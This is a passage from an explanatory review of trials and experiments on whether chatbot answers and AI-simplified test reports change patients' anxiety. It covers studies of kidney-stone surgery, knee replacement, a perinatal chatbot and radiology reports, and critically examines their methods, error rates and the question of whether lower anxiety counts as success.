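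Chatbots also usually have less information about the patient than the doctors in these studies had. The consultant looked inside his patients' stomachs before telling them that nothing was seriously wrong, and he didn't reassure the ten whose results didn't justify it. A chatbot usually has only the user's description, sometimes with records or test results. It might calm a patient with indigestion just as effectively, even when an examination would show that reassurance wasn't justified.

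## Trials in which patients questioned a chatbot

Several teams have run randomised trials in which patients got answers from a chatbot and then rated their anxiety. Nearly all took place in hospitals, with patients awaiting surgery or cancer treatment. In three of the trials, patients who got a chatbot's answers were less anxious afterwards than patients who got the usual explanations from staff. Extra time with a urologist calmed patients more than a chatbot did. The longest trial lasted a year and found no effect on anxiety.

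### Kidney-stone surgery

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*, measured patients' anxiety four times in less than a day, so their trial tracks more closely than the others how relief from a chatbot comes and goes. They recruited 75 adults who were about to have urinary stones removed at a hospital in Dongguan, China, in late 2024. Twelve hours before the operation, a urologist gave every patient the same standard consultation. Then 25 patients questioned OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for half an hour, 25 questioned Baidu's Ernie Bot 3.5, and 25 spent another half hour with a urologist. Patients asked whether they needed the surgery, whether they could still take their blood pressure tablets and whether insurance would cover the cost.

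The researchers used a short form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory with a cut-off of 9.5 for state anxiety. These are the median scores.

| Time | ChatGPT | Ernie Bot | Urologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before surgery, before the session | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Straight after the session | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 hours before surgery | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 hours after surgery | 8 | 12 | 6 |

All three groups were calmer straight after the session, but only the urologist's patients had a median score below the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues express the gaps between groups as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Straight after the session, the urologist's advantage over ChatGPT was 1.3 and ChatGPT's over Ernie Bot was 1.1.

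About nine hours later, some of the relief had gone. The ChatGPT group's median anxiety score had fallen by four points and then risen by two. The score for the urologist's patients had fallen by five and risen by only one, and the Ernie Bot group's was back to about where it started. Surgery was also nine hours closer, which would make most people more anxious. Because every patient had an extra session of some kind, the trial can't show how anxious they would have been after the standard consultation alone.

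ChatGPT received higher ratings than the urologist for both empathy and detail (8 out of 10 against 6 for each), and patients asked it about twice as many questions. Yet its patients were not the calmest, which suggests that empathy and detail are not all that matters. Perhaps a urologist also raises patients' expectation of rescue, a term in Salkovskis's formula, because a urologist can treat them. Ernie Bot scored 4 for empathy and 5 for detail. Its answers were cautious but contained no errors, while reviewers found three errors in ChatGPT's.

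Three hours after surgery, every patient in the Ernie Bot group was more anxious than every patient in the urologist group, according to the test statistic that Zhang and colleagues report. A half-hour conversation is unlikely to separate two groups of 25 people so completely, and another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of these effects. The patients knew whether a urologist or Ernie Bot had answered their questions. They were also relatively healthy, and Zhang and colleagues had excluded people who had severe anxiety disorders or refused to use AI.

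### Other trials before surgery and chemotherapy

Most of the other hospital trials tested a chatbot used alongside staff. In *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 patients awaiting a knee replacement to one of two kinds of consent discussion. In one, the surgeon answered questions in the usual way. In the other, the doctor shortened each question to 20 words or fewer, a colleague typed it into GPT-4, and the doctor checked and explained the reply.

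Gan and colleagues measured anxiety with the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which scores anxiety from 0 to 21. The 55 patients who completed the study started with average scores of 13.5 in the ChatGPT group and 13.4 in the other group. The averages were 10.5 and 12.8 after the discussion, and 8.3 and 10.7 five days after surgery. The differences between the groups at these two points correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.6 and 0.7. The gap in anxiety persisted even though pain and knee function were about the same in both groups.

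*Effect of a ChatGPT-based digital counseling intervention on anxiety and depression* (2025) reports a two-centre trial of newly diagnosed cancer patients who hadn't yet had chemotherapy. The researchers randomly assigned 160 patients to ChatGPT-assisted counselling or clinician-led education and analysed 150 of them. They measured anxiety before the second cycle of chemotherapy. Cycles usually last two to four weeks, so this measurement is better evidence of lasting relief than a score taken as a chat ends, but it doesn't show whether patients stayed calm without asking again.

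The researchers also calculated that ChatGPT users had 18.7 times the odds of a reduction in anxiety, but the margin of error is wide, from 4 to 88. The difference in anxiety scores, two points on a 21-point scale, is a better indication of how much calmer they were. Reviewers judged 88.5% of ChatGPT's answers appropriate. Most of the inaccuracies were in advice about diet and sexual health.

The largest of these hospital trials, at Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center, included 268 men about to have their prostates removed for cancer. Zheng Liu and colleagues presented the results in February 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload*. They collected patients' questions, about 13 each, and an LLM-based system wrote personalised answers for 138 of the men. The other 130 had standard communication with staff.

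Liu and colleagues measured anxiety with the GAD-7, a seven-item questionnaire that is also scored from 0 to 21. The table shows their result beside those of the other two trials.

| Trial | When anxiety was measured | Chatbot group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues, average | After the consent discussion | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Gan and colleagues, average | Five days after surgery | 8.3 | 10.7 |
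| ChatGPT counselling for cancer, median | Before the second chemotherapy cycle | 6 | 8 |
| Fudan trial, median | After communication, before surgery | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The gap was largest in the Fudan trial, but the GAD-7 questionnaire is poorly suited to measuring an immediate change. It normally covers the past two weeks, so patients who filled it in shortly after reading some answers were mostly rating days before they had read them. If their scores fell anyway, they may have been reporting how they felt at that moment. The researchers also assigned patients by hospital room. This kept men in neighbouring beds from getting different treatment, but roommates can calm or frighten each other, so the 268 patients provide less independent evidence than the same number assigned individually would.

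Doctors in the Fudan trial spent an average of 10.8 minutes communicating with patients in the AI group and 19.4 minutes with the others. The ASCO Post gives the second figure in months, evidently a misprint. An exploratory analysis suggested that the AI answers could reduce anxiety even without a consultation. Using a chatbot without a consultation is closer to how people use one at home, but these men already had a diagnosis, a surgeon and a date for the operation.

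A trial with an older model had a less clear result. Yahagi and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3.5 with education from anaesthesia nurses, with 50 surgical patients in each group. *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology*, a review, reports no overall difference in anxiety between the groups but a significant difference in how their scores changed over time. It interprets the second finding as favouring ChatGPT. The lack of an overall difference among 100 patients doesn't establish that ChatGPT and nurses calm patients equally well.

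### A year with a perinatal chatbot

In *JAMA Network Open*, Norell and colleagues published a much longer trial of Rosie, a generative AI chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to Rosie, and half joined a monthly children's book club.

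After 12 months, the average GAD-7 score was 0.10 points higher in the Rosie group, with a margin of error from 0.77 points lower to 0.96 points higher. Depression scores were 0.23 points lower, also well within the margin of error. The trial therefore rules out an average fall in anxiety of one point or more, at least for people like those in the trial.

The median GAD-7 score at the start was 2 out of 21, so most participants had little anxiety to relieve. The book club may also have helped its members, who got a book each month and could contact the study staff. And a questionnaire completed after a year could easily miss short-lived effects, such as a mother feeling better or worse after asking Rosie about a rash.

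Parents who used the chatbot Rosie more scored 1.63 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, than those who used it less, although they slept about half an hour longer. Norell and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use Rosie heavily, so more anxious parents may have asked more questions. They also paid participants 50 cents a question, up to $45, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how worried participants were.

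Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months. The researchers say this could be due to greater awareness of symptoms, differences in reporting, an imbalance between the groups or chance. If the chatbot did make women notice more symptoms, it may have worried some and helped others get care they needed. The difference didn't appear in analyses that used measurements from throughout the year.

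*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports a small pilot that compared the Rosie chatbot with a book club. Over three months, anxiety fell by an average of 2.00 points among 15 Rosie users, a statistically significant drop. It also fell by 1.46 points among the 13 mothers in the book club, and the difference between the groups was well within what chance could produce. Without the book club group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the drop among its users.

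Rosie also had more safeguards than a general chatbot. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* describes an earlier pilot with 29 women, in which the chatbot drew its answers from a prepared knowledge base. If it detected a possible emergency, it sent hotline information, and a social worker contacted the woman within 24 hours.

### Two studies that didn't test the chatbot's effect on anxiety

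Two other studies involved both chatbots and anxiety questionnaires, but neither can show whether the chatbot changed anyone's anxiety.

In *Application of Narrative and AI-Assisted Follow-Up After Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* (2025), Wang, Peng and colleagues randomly assigned men to get either standard information about recovery and painkillers or that information plus a ten-minute video of patients' stories. Both groups could use a chatbot through the messaging app WeChat. About 72% of the men without the video and 74% of those with it had chatbot follow-up, while the rest exchanged messages with staff. Of the 475 men assigned, 388 completed the 30 days of follow-up.

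Anxiety rose sharply after surgery in both groups. The average GAD-7 score went from 2.1 to 10.0 by day 14 without the video, and from 2.2 to 7.1 with it. By day 30, both groups were down to about 5.4. The video seems to have helped, and its effect was similar whether men had follow-up from the chatbot or from staff. But the researchers introduced the chatbot after the trial had begun, so whether a man got it depended largely on when he enrolled. The chatbot's own effect on anxiety therefore remains unclear.

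Swelling and bruising were strongly associated with anxiety at day 14. Wang and colleagues describe men who worried out of proportion to their symptoms and repeatedly messaged staff about them. A chatbot could answer all of those messages, and it reduced the time staff spent on each exchange from 7.9 minutes to 2.3. The researchers didn't report whether men who kept asking became calmer.

In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) studied consent discussions with 36 patients awaiting hip replacements at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The first 12 patients spoke only to a doctor. For the next 12, the doctor typed their questions into GPT-4o and read the replies aloud. For the last 12, the researchers gave the model a document about the operation and the hospital's procedures and told it to answer only from that, a method called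 retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers didn't assign patients to the groups at random, and patients completed the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory only before the discussion.

The study is more informative about whether a chatbot's reassurance would be justified. Doctors found partly or wholly false information in 15 of 39 answers from the ordinary model and in 5 of 52 from the version with the hospital document. They corrected the mistakes before the patients left, but a patient calmed or frightened by one of those 15 answers at home would have had nobody there to correct it.

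Most patients said they would prefer a human clinician with less accurate information to a more accurate AI working alone. Their anxiety level made no difference to this preference. Chatbots may be less able to reassure people who distrust them, though Donner and colleagues didn't test this.

### How far the results apply to people asking at home

The hospital patients already knew what was wrong with them. A man awaiting kidney-stone surgery wants to know how much it will hurt and when he can go home, and a chatbot can usually tell him. In terms of Salkovskis's formula, the answers can make the operation seem less awful or easier to cope with. The man with the twitching calf wants to know whether he has a fatal disease. A chatbot can tell him that it's unlikely, but it can't examine his leg, and he may have no appointment with anyone who will.

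Clinicians also limited the risks. In the knee-replacement trial, the doctor filtered both the questions and the answers. In the kidney-stone trial, patients spoke to the chatbots directly, but for only half an hour, and their operation came next regardless of what they had read. Someone using a chatbot alone, by contrast, can keep asking questions for as long as they are worried. Rosie's users had open-ended access, but they were mostly calm to begin with.

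The hospital trials largely left out the people most likely to get caught in that cycle. Gan and colleagues excluded patients with mental disorders. The circumcision study did too, and it also excluded men with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more. The main comparisons did not separate people with high and low health anxiety, so an overall average would hide the kind of split that Lucock and colleagues found among gastroscopy patients.

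It's also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the answers themselves. Patients may feel better cared for when they see that staff have arranged a new service for them and their questions are answered one by one. In the knee-replacement trial, the chatbot group had attention from both the doctor and the colleagues operating ChatGPT. Researchers also can't easily hide from patients whether they are using a chatbot, so enthusiasm for the technology, or disappointment at missing out on it, can affect the ratings.

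Giving the comparison group equal attention would help. In a trial registration on the website Syfrah, researchers plan to explain the role of AI in surgical care to one group and give the other an equally long supportive conversation with a nurse. The kidney-stone trial came close to this by giving each group half an hour, and the human did better.

The comparison group may also matter in research on therapy chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found that they reduced anxiety by 0.28 standard deviations compared with groups that got no active alternative and by 0.18 compared with groups that did, but the difference between the two figures wasn't statistically significant. The figures are only a rough guide here because these chatbots teach people to manage anxiety or depression and don't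 mainly answer medical questions.

Newer models have replaced every model named in these trials, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Ernie Bot 3.5. The error rates are the findings most likely to be out of date, because they depend on the model and the documents it can use. Patients' reactions to a clear answer may have changed less. But newer chatbots may be more persuasive, and the old trials can't show whether that makes relief last longer or only makes patients more likely to return for more reassurance.

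### The missing trial

No published randomised trial appears to have compared a chatbot with either a search engine or no information for its effect on anxiety in people with worrying, undiagnosed symptoms. Randomised trials of any kind are rare in this area. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review of research on a family of Chinese language models, found only one randomised trial among 105 articles on patient education and communication. *Dr. Google vs. Dr. ChatGPT in Online Health Self-Consultation* reviews studies of both tools but concentrates on accuracy, bias, information quality and possible harms.

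*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, compared DeepSeek with a search engine. It recruited 6,360 adults and gave each of them one of 48 invented cases. Participants guessed the diagnosis and how urgently the person needed care, looked the case up with one of the two tools, and answered again. The registration describes measures of diagnosis and urgency but doesn't mention anxiety. Levine and Mehrotra's similar study of web searching did ask about anxiety, but it also used invented cases.

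Another experiment used real sensations but no LLM chatbot. Researchers had 147 people, nearly all of them students, breathe too fast until they felt symptoms, then randomly assigned them to google the causes, use a medical app or wait. Those who googled or used the app reported more health anxiety and a stronger need to see a doctor than those who waited, and the two tools had similar effects. Looking up a symptom can therefore cause alarm even when its cause is harmless. But the symptoms were brief, and an app that suggests diagnoses may affect people differently from a chatbot that can answer follow-up questions.

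More chatbot trials are coming, but those registered so far also involve surgical patients. *The impact of ChatGPT on preoperative anxiety and postoperative depression*, registered with ISRCTN, describes a randomised trial with women having caesarean sections in Ankara. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention* describes a planned trial with patients having stomach or bowel surgery. These trials may show whether the earlier results hold up, but they won't show how chatbots affect patients who aren't having surgery.

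To fill this gap, researchers could recruit people who have a new, non-urgent symptom and a doctor's appointment a week or two away, and randomly assign them to discuss the symptom with a chatbot, search the web, read a short leaflet or do an unrelated task for the same length of time. No such trial has been done for web searching either. Participants would rate their anxiety just before and just after, the next day, and just before the appointment. The researchers would also need to record how often people looked up the symptom again, including with tools other than the one assigned. Otherwise, they could not distinguish someone who stayed calm for a week from someone who asked for reassurance every night.

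The trial would have to be much larger than most of those in hospitals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.8, which gives their 25 patients per group. Detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 175 per group. Finding out whether the chatbot's effect differs by 0.3 between people with high and low health anxiety takes about four times as many, or 700 per group, even if the two kinds of people are equally common.

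After the appointment, the doctor's findings would show which patients had been right to feel calm or alarmed. Some diagnoses take longer than one visit, so the researchers would also have to check medical records months later. Few patients in such a group would be seriously ill, so even a trial with 700 people in each arm might include too few to measure how often a chatbot falsely reassures someone with a serious illness.

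## Experiments with test results explained by AI

Test results are easier to study than symptoms, because every participant can read the same report. In one large experiment, people read either a radiologist's brain scan report or a chatbot's simplified version of it, and the two groups were equally anxious afterwards. Other researchers gave everyone the original first and the simplified version second. Anxiety fell, but that design can't show whether the simpler wording was the reason.

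### Why patients see results before talking to a doctor

American hospitals used to hold back results that might upset patients until a doctor had read them and made a plan, according to *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging*. A federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act ended most of these delays in April 2021. Hospitals now release nearly all results as soon as they are ready, usually through a patient portal, a website or app where patients can read their records. Patients in the UK can read theirs in the NHS App.

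Radiologists write their reports for other doctors, so a patient may come across an alarming term hours or days before anyone explains it. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* describes a woman who received a screening report at 8:30 one evening. It mentioned a "splenic artery aneurysm", a bulge in the artery that supplies the spleen. Her appointment to discuss the scan was at least a day away, and she had no number to call. After a quick online search, she believed she had a 10% chance of an imminent, fatal rupture, and she drove to the emergency room in a panic.

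Bryan Steitz and colleagues surveyed 8,139 people at four US medical centres for *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (2023), and 96% wanted their results immediately, even if no clinician had reviewed them. *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* (Ross, Salmi and Lin, 2026) reports that the share was almost the same among people whose results were abnormal. In Steitz's survey, 16.5% of patients with abnormal results said that reading them before hearing from a clinician had made them more worried, compared with 5.0% of patients with normal results.

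A newer survey, *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, 2026), suggests that opening a result usually brings relief. It covered 13,898 patients of a medical centre in Nashville whose records confirmed that they had viewed their results. While waiting, 28% were at least somewhat anxious. After looking, most felt calmer or no different, and only 4.6% felt worse, although two-thirds had recently received at least one abnormal result.

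Abnormal results in general were not clearly associated with a rise in anxiety, but tests that could diagnose cancer were. Patients who had been more anxious while waiting were also more likely to feel worse after looking at their results, which resembles the pattern among Lucock and colleagues' gastroscopy patients. However, people rated their earlier anxiety after they knew the result, so a bad result may have affected how they remembered the wait. Only about a fifth of the patients who received the survey completed it.

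For many patients, then, an AI explanation has little fear to remove. It could matter most to the minority who feel worse.

### The belief that jargon causes the fear

Radiologists have argued for more than 20 years that patients panic because they can't follow the terminology in their reports. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, trace the history of this belief and add that patients in online forums also often blame jargon for their distress. If this explanation is right, plain-language reports should calm people.

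Evidence from before chatbots gives this idea only partial support. *The Effects of Web-Based Patient Access to Laboratory Results in British Columbia* (Mák, Smith Fowler and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,047 users of an online results service with 1,245 people who got their results in other ways. The service showed patients the same laboratory report that doctors received, with no explanation. Its users were less confident that they understood their results (76% against 85%), but they were no more anxious. About 14% of those who first learned their results online scored 50 or more on a 100-point anxiety scale, compared with 15% of the comparison group.

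Within the online group, though, one kind of confusion was associated with anxiety. Among people who weren't sure whether they needed to follow up with their doctor, 20.0% scored 50 or more, compared with 11.9% of those who were sure. Uncertainty about the next step may have made people anxious. But a borderline or worrying result is also more likely to leave someone unsure what to do, so the result itself may explain both the uncertainty and the anxiety.

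A patient can understand every word of a report and still not know what to do about it. Ross and colleagues attribute distress over a test result to the threat to the patient's health, uncertainty, and lack of control over when the news arrives and when a doctor will call. Simpler wording directly addresses only part of the uncertainty.

### The brain MRI experiment

Alarifi and colleagues tested the jargon theory on 803 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each received 25 cents. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.2 to explain in simple terms one real, anonymised report of a man's brain MRI, which included images of the veins. They randomly assigned 402 participants to read the original report and 401 to read ChatGPT's version. Participants then took a seven-point quiz on the report and answered three questions about their anxiety.

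| | Original report | AI-simplified report |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 7 | 5.61 | 5.78 |
| Anxiety, from 1 to 5 | 3.23 | 3.24 |

The gain in understanding was statistically significant but small, equivalent to one extra correct answer for every six readers. Anxiety was nearly the same between the groups. The published averages and spreads give a margin of error of about 0.12 points either way on the anxiety difference, so the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect on these readers.

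However, the experiment is a weaker test of the jargon theory than it looks, because it barely changed how confused people were. Those who read the original report already got 80% of the quiz right, so ChatGPT had little confusion to clear up. Alarifi and colleagues say that their results refute the idea that confusion causes anxiety, but testing that idea requires a report that confuses people and an explanation that makes it much clearer.

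Alarifi and colleagues base that claim largely on a correlation. Participants who understood the report better were slightly more anxious (r = 0.18), and so were those with higher general health literacy (r = 0.28). They call this a "paradox of clarity". They argue that jargon can protect patients, because someone who learns that a scan shows a lesion, but not that the lesion is harmless, is worse off than someone who understood nothing and waited for the doctor.

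That may happen to some patients, but a correlation of 0.18 is weak evidence for it. Squaring the correlation shows that only about 3% of the variation in anxiety goes along with understanding, as measured by quiz scores.

The correlation doesn't show a cause either, because the researchers randomly assigned the reports, not how well people understood them. A conscientious participant might read closely, do well on the quiz and also try seriously to imagine being a patient, as instructed. Someone hurrying to earn 25 cents might answer everything at random. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 5 average 3, a little below the participants' average of 3.2, so careless participants would score lower on both measures on average and create a positive correlation even if understanding the reports frightened nobody.

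Some participants may have answered carelessly, since more than 80% had a university degree but 73% scored below "adequate" on a reading test of health literacy.

Even if the whole correlation of 0.18 between understanding and anxiety were causal, the experiment couldn't have detected the effect. ChatGPT's version raised understanding by about 0.12 standard deviations, which would raise anxiety by only about 0.02 standard deviations, far too little to detect among 803 people. The identical anxiety scores therefore neither support nor rule out the jargon theory or the paradox of clarity.

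The participants were also reading about somebody else's brain. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two versions fair, but only for the mild concern people feel in an invented role. The experiment therefore can't show whether a simplified report relieves severe fear. The researchers didn't measure anxiety beforehand, so we can't tell whether either version raised it.

The researchers took the three anxiety questions from separate questionnaires on health anxiety, general anxiety and pain, and reworded them to refer to the report. Together the questions could detect a large difference between the groups. But nobody has established what an average of 3.2 means for a patient, and the question about dwelling on pain is poorly suited to a reader who has none. In *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, Xanthos (2026) draws the suitably modest conclusion that a small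 gain in understanding did not come with lower anxiety.

### Studies in which everyone read the original first

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, studied real patients reading their own results. They recruited 100 people at a heart hospital in Xiamen, China, half with chronic heart failure and half who had had a heart attack. All were having a repeat echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Each patient received the standard report and then a plain-language one written by DeepSeek-V3.2 and checked by a clinician.

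The patients completed a six-item version of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, scored from 6 to 24, at three points:

| Time | Average anxiety |
|---|---|
| After the scan | 8.38 |
| After the standard report | 20.14 |
| After the AI report | 12.78 |

At face value, the standard report made patients much more anxious, and the AI version reversed about 60% of that increase. The patients were still more anxious than before they read anything.

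Because participants always read the documents in the same order, their anxiety might have fallen even if the second document had repeated the first. Suppose a man reads that his left ventricle is enlarged and fills in the questionnaire while the news is fresh. By the time he has read the second document and answers again, he has had time to get over the shock. He also knows that someone designed the second document to help him, and he may answer accordingly. And because his score after the first document was unusually high, his next would probably be lower anyway (regression to the mean).

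Sun and colleagues acknowledge all this and describe the 36% fall as an upper limit on the AI report's effect. They thought it unethical to withhold the standard report, so they didn't randomise patients. But they could have given everyone the standard report and then randomly chosen half to complete the last questionnaire just before reading the AI version instead of just after. Every patient would still have received both reports, and the difference between the halves would have shown how much of the fall was due to the AI version.

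The scores are also strangely uniform. After the scan, they averaged 8.38 with a standard deviation of only 0.49. Since the scores were whole numbers, practically every patient must have scored 8 or 9. A hundred people with serious heart disease would normally vary much more, which is a reason to distrust the exact figures until another hospital has repeated the study.

Juan Serna, Jae Ho Sohn and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, found a similar fall in a much larger group. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes how they recruited 1,815 people from Prolific, an online pool of study volunteers, and asked them to imagine that they were patients. Participants read three lung cancer screening reports: one negative, one showing no cancer but several complicated incidental findings, and one highly suspicious for cancer. They answered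 questions after reading each original report, and again after reading a ChatGPT summary of it that a radiologist had checked.

Understanding improved and self-rated anxiety fell for all three reports, including the suspicious one. *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* found that anxiety fell more among people who rated their English or health literacy as low. That fits the jargon theory, since these readers would have struggled most with the original. It may also help explain why the brain MRI experiment, whose participants mostly understood the original, found no difference. But the order was again fixed, and people who found the originals hardest may also have been the most relieved to read something clear.

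Researchers can avoid the problem by varying the order. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients read an original report and an AI summary in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the summaries as more readable, comprehensible and useful, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for order. Patients' preference for simpler text therefore doesn't depend on reading it second. Nobody has shown that the text's effect on anxiety is also independent of order.

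The studies also tested different kinds of explanation. Alarifi and colleagues asked only for an explanation in simple terms. The heart system also had the patient's diagnosis and an earlier scan, and its reports explained whether the heart had changed and answered questions the patient was likely to have. A man with heart failure may care less about what "ejection fraction" means than about whether his has improved since last time. In their comments, Serna's participants most often wanted clearer guidance on what to do next and how urgent it was.

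A small trial of explanations by people suggests the same. Xanthos describes 44 patients who had an MRI for back pain and received either a factual explanation of their report or reassurance that the findings were normal changes. Six weeks later, the reassured group was doing better on pain, confidence in managing it and quality of life. A later review rated this evidence as low certainty.

### Studies that measured preference or understanding instead

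Several other studies are often cited as evidence that AI explanations comfort patients, although the researchers didn't report anyone's anxiety.

Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, collected 2,965 evaluations from 314 patients at two centres in Milan. The patients compared ten radiologists' reports with versions that ChatGPT-4 had cut to 50 words. They saw each pair in random order, without knowing who or what had written each version. They preferred the AI version in 63.3% of the evaluations, and the share was similar for reports clear of disease (64.8%) and reports highly suggestive of cancer (62.4%).

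Patients also rated the AI versions higher for empathy. But they were reading strangers' results, and Magni and colleagues measured neither anxiety nor actual comprehension. Patients may prefer the clearer of two reports even if it frightens them more.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Patient Comprehension and Risk Perception* (2026) gave 208 patients a ChatGPT summary of a pathology report from a colonoscopy, and 83% found it beneficial. ChatGPT also rated how concerning the report was on a scale from 1 to 10. It gave the report a 6, while 33 pathologists gave it an average of 2.75.

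This is one of the few studies to compare how worrying an AI makes a result sound with an expert's judgement. It shows that a popular explanation can still give unwarranted cause for worry. One rating of one report doesn't establish that ChatGPT generally exaggerates, and because the researchers didn't report patients' anxiety, we don't know whether the 6 frightened anyone. Readers might also interpret the scale differently from a pathologist, since someone who has just had a colonoscopy could easily take 6 out of 10 to mean "probably cancer".

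In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), Philipp Prucker and colleagues gave 200 cancer patients the results of their routine CT scans. Half received the standard report, and half received a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 and corrected by a radiologist. The researchers assigned patients alternately, which is less secure than random assignment because staff can predict which version the next patient will get.

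Patients read the simplified reports in a median of two minutes instead of seven and found them much easier to understand. The trial didn't measure anxiety, though it would have been an excellent opportunity to do so, since the patients had cancer and were learning whether it had spread or shrunk.

The table shows how few of these studies combine an anxiety measure with patients' own results.

| Results explained | Readers | Their own results? | Anxiety reported? |
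|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 803 online participants | No | Yes, once, after reading |
| Echocardiogram | 100 heart patients | Yes | Yes, three times |
| Lung screening CT | 1,815 online volunteers | No | Yes, after each version |
| Breast imaging | 314 patients | No | No |
| Colonoscopy pathology | 208 patients | No | No |
| Cancer CT | 200 cancer patients | Yes | No |

Only the echocardiogram study has both, and it had no comparison group. All three studies that report anxiety last measured it shortly after participants finished reading, so they do not show whether the worry returned that night or the next week.

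### How clear and accurate the explanations are

Researchers know much more about the quality of simplified reports than about their emotional effects. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. On average, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 and of the simplified versions at 4.04. The reading level fell from that of a university student to that of a child aged 11 to 13.

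These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, which can differ widely from how well they actually did. Alabed and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same. In the brain MRI experiment, quiz scores improved by 0.17 points out of 7. The participants were unusually well educated, which probably explains some of the contrast with the ratings. But a patient who wrongly believes she has understood her report may be calm for no good reason, and she is less likely to ask her doctor about it.

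About 7.2% of the simplified reports contained an error, meaning that something was wrong, missing or made up. About 0.9% contained an error serious enough to matter clinically, but only two studies reported this figure. Serious errors were more common in the study by Prucker and colleagues, where, before correction, 4% of the simplified reports contained a severe factual error and 4% left out something important. Like the error rates in the hospital trials, these may be out of date, since GPT-4 already scored higher for accuracy than GPT-3.5 in the review.

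None of these percentages separates errors that frighten patients from errors that falsely reassure them. Leaving something out can falsely reassure a patient, for example if a summary of a chest scan omits a small nodule that needs another look in three months. Invented information can frighten a patient. When Sun and colleagues tested their heart system on 60 old cases, it made one mistake of this kind, wrongly inferring from an abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker.

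In the heart, lung and cancer studies, a clinician checked the AI's text before any participant saw it. None of the 38 studies in the review looked at patients using a chatbot to simplify their own reports without that check. Prucker and colleagues advise patients not to simplify their reports with a chatbot unless a physician helps or reviews the result, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025). This advice may be hard to follow when patients can't reach a physician over the weekend.

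### Whether a bad result should calm anyone

Researchers in this area usually count lower anxiety as success. That makes sense when a result is normal, but it is much less obvious when a scan shows a growing tumour.

Liz Salmi, a co-author of *Don't Worry, We'll Call You*, has lived with a slow-growing malignant brain tumour for more than a decade. One of her scans came back as "suspicious for tumor progression". In the paper, Ross and colleagues argue that such a result causes two kinds of anxiety. The first is distress at the news itself, which is unavoidable, and they write that a patient who reads those words "should feel something". The second is avoidable and comes from not knowing what a phrase means or when someone will call. On this view, a good explanation of a bad result should leave the patient less confused and less alone, but not necessarily calm.

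An explanation can also make someone rightly more anxious. Salmi's report began with a "new enhancing nodular FLAIR hyperintensity", which would mean nothing to most people. A patient who read only that far might feel fine until a chatbot told her that her tumour was probably growing. The jargon had protected her, as Alarifi and colleagues would say, but only by hiding the truth until she looked it up or her doctor rang. If the report recommended an urgent appointment, her calm could have been dangerous.

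By Salkovskis's formula, a clear account of bad news could raise or lower anxiety. It may make illness seem more likely and more awful, but it may also raise the expectation of rescue, for instance by explaining that the tumour can be treated. A fall in a patient's anxiety score could therefore mean that she has learned there is a good treatment or that she has failed to grasp how ill she is.

This makes the lung screening result for the suspicious scan ambiguous. After reading the summary, participants felt less anxious, and more of them said they would wait for their scheduled appointment instead of contacting a doctor the same day. The shift was smaller than for the complicated but cancer-free scan, as we'd hope if readers were responding to the real danger, and waiting may have been reasonable. But some participants still got the next step wrong for the more serious results, and feeling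 calmer was not an improvement for them.

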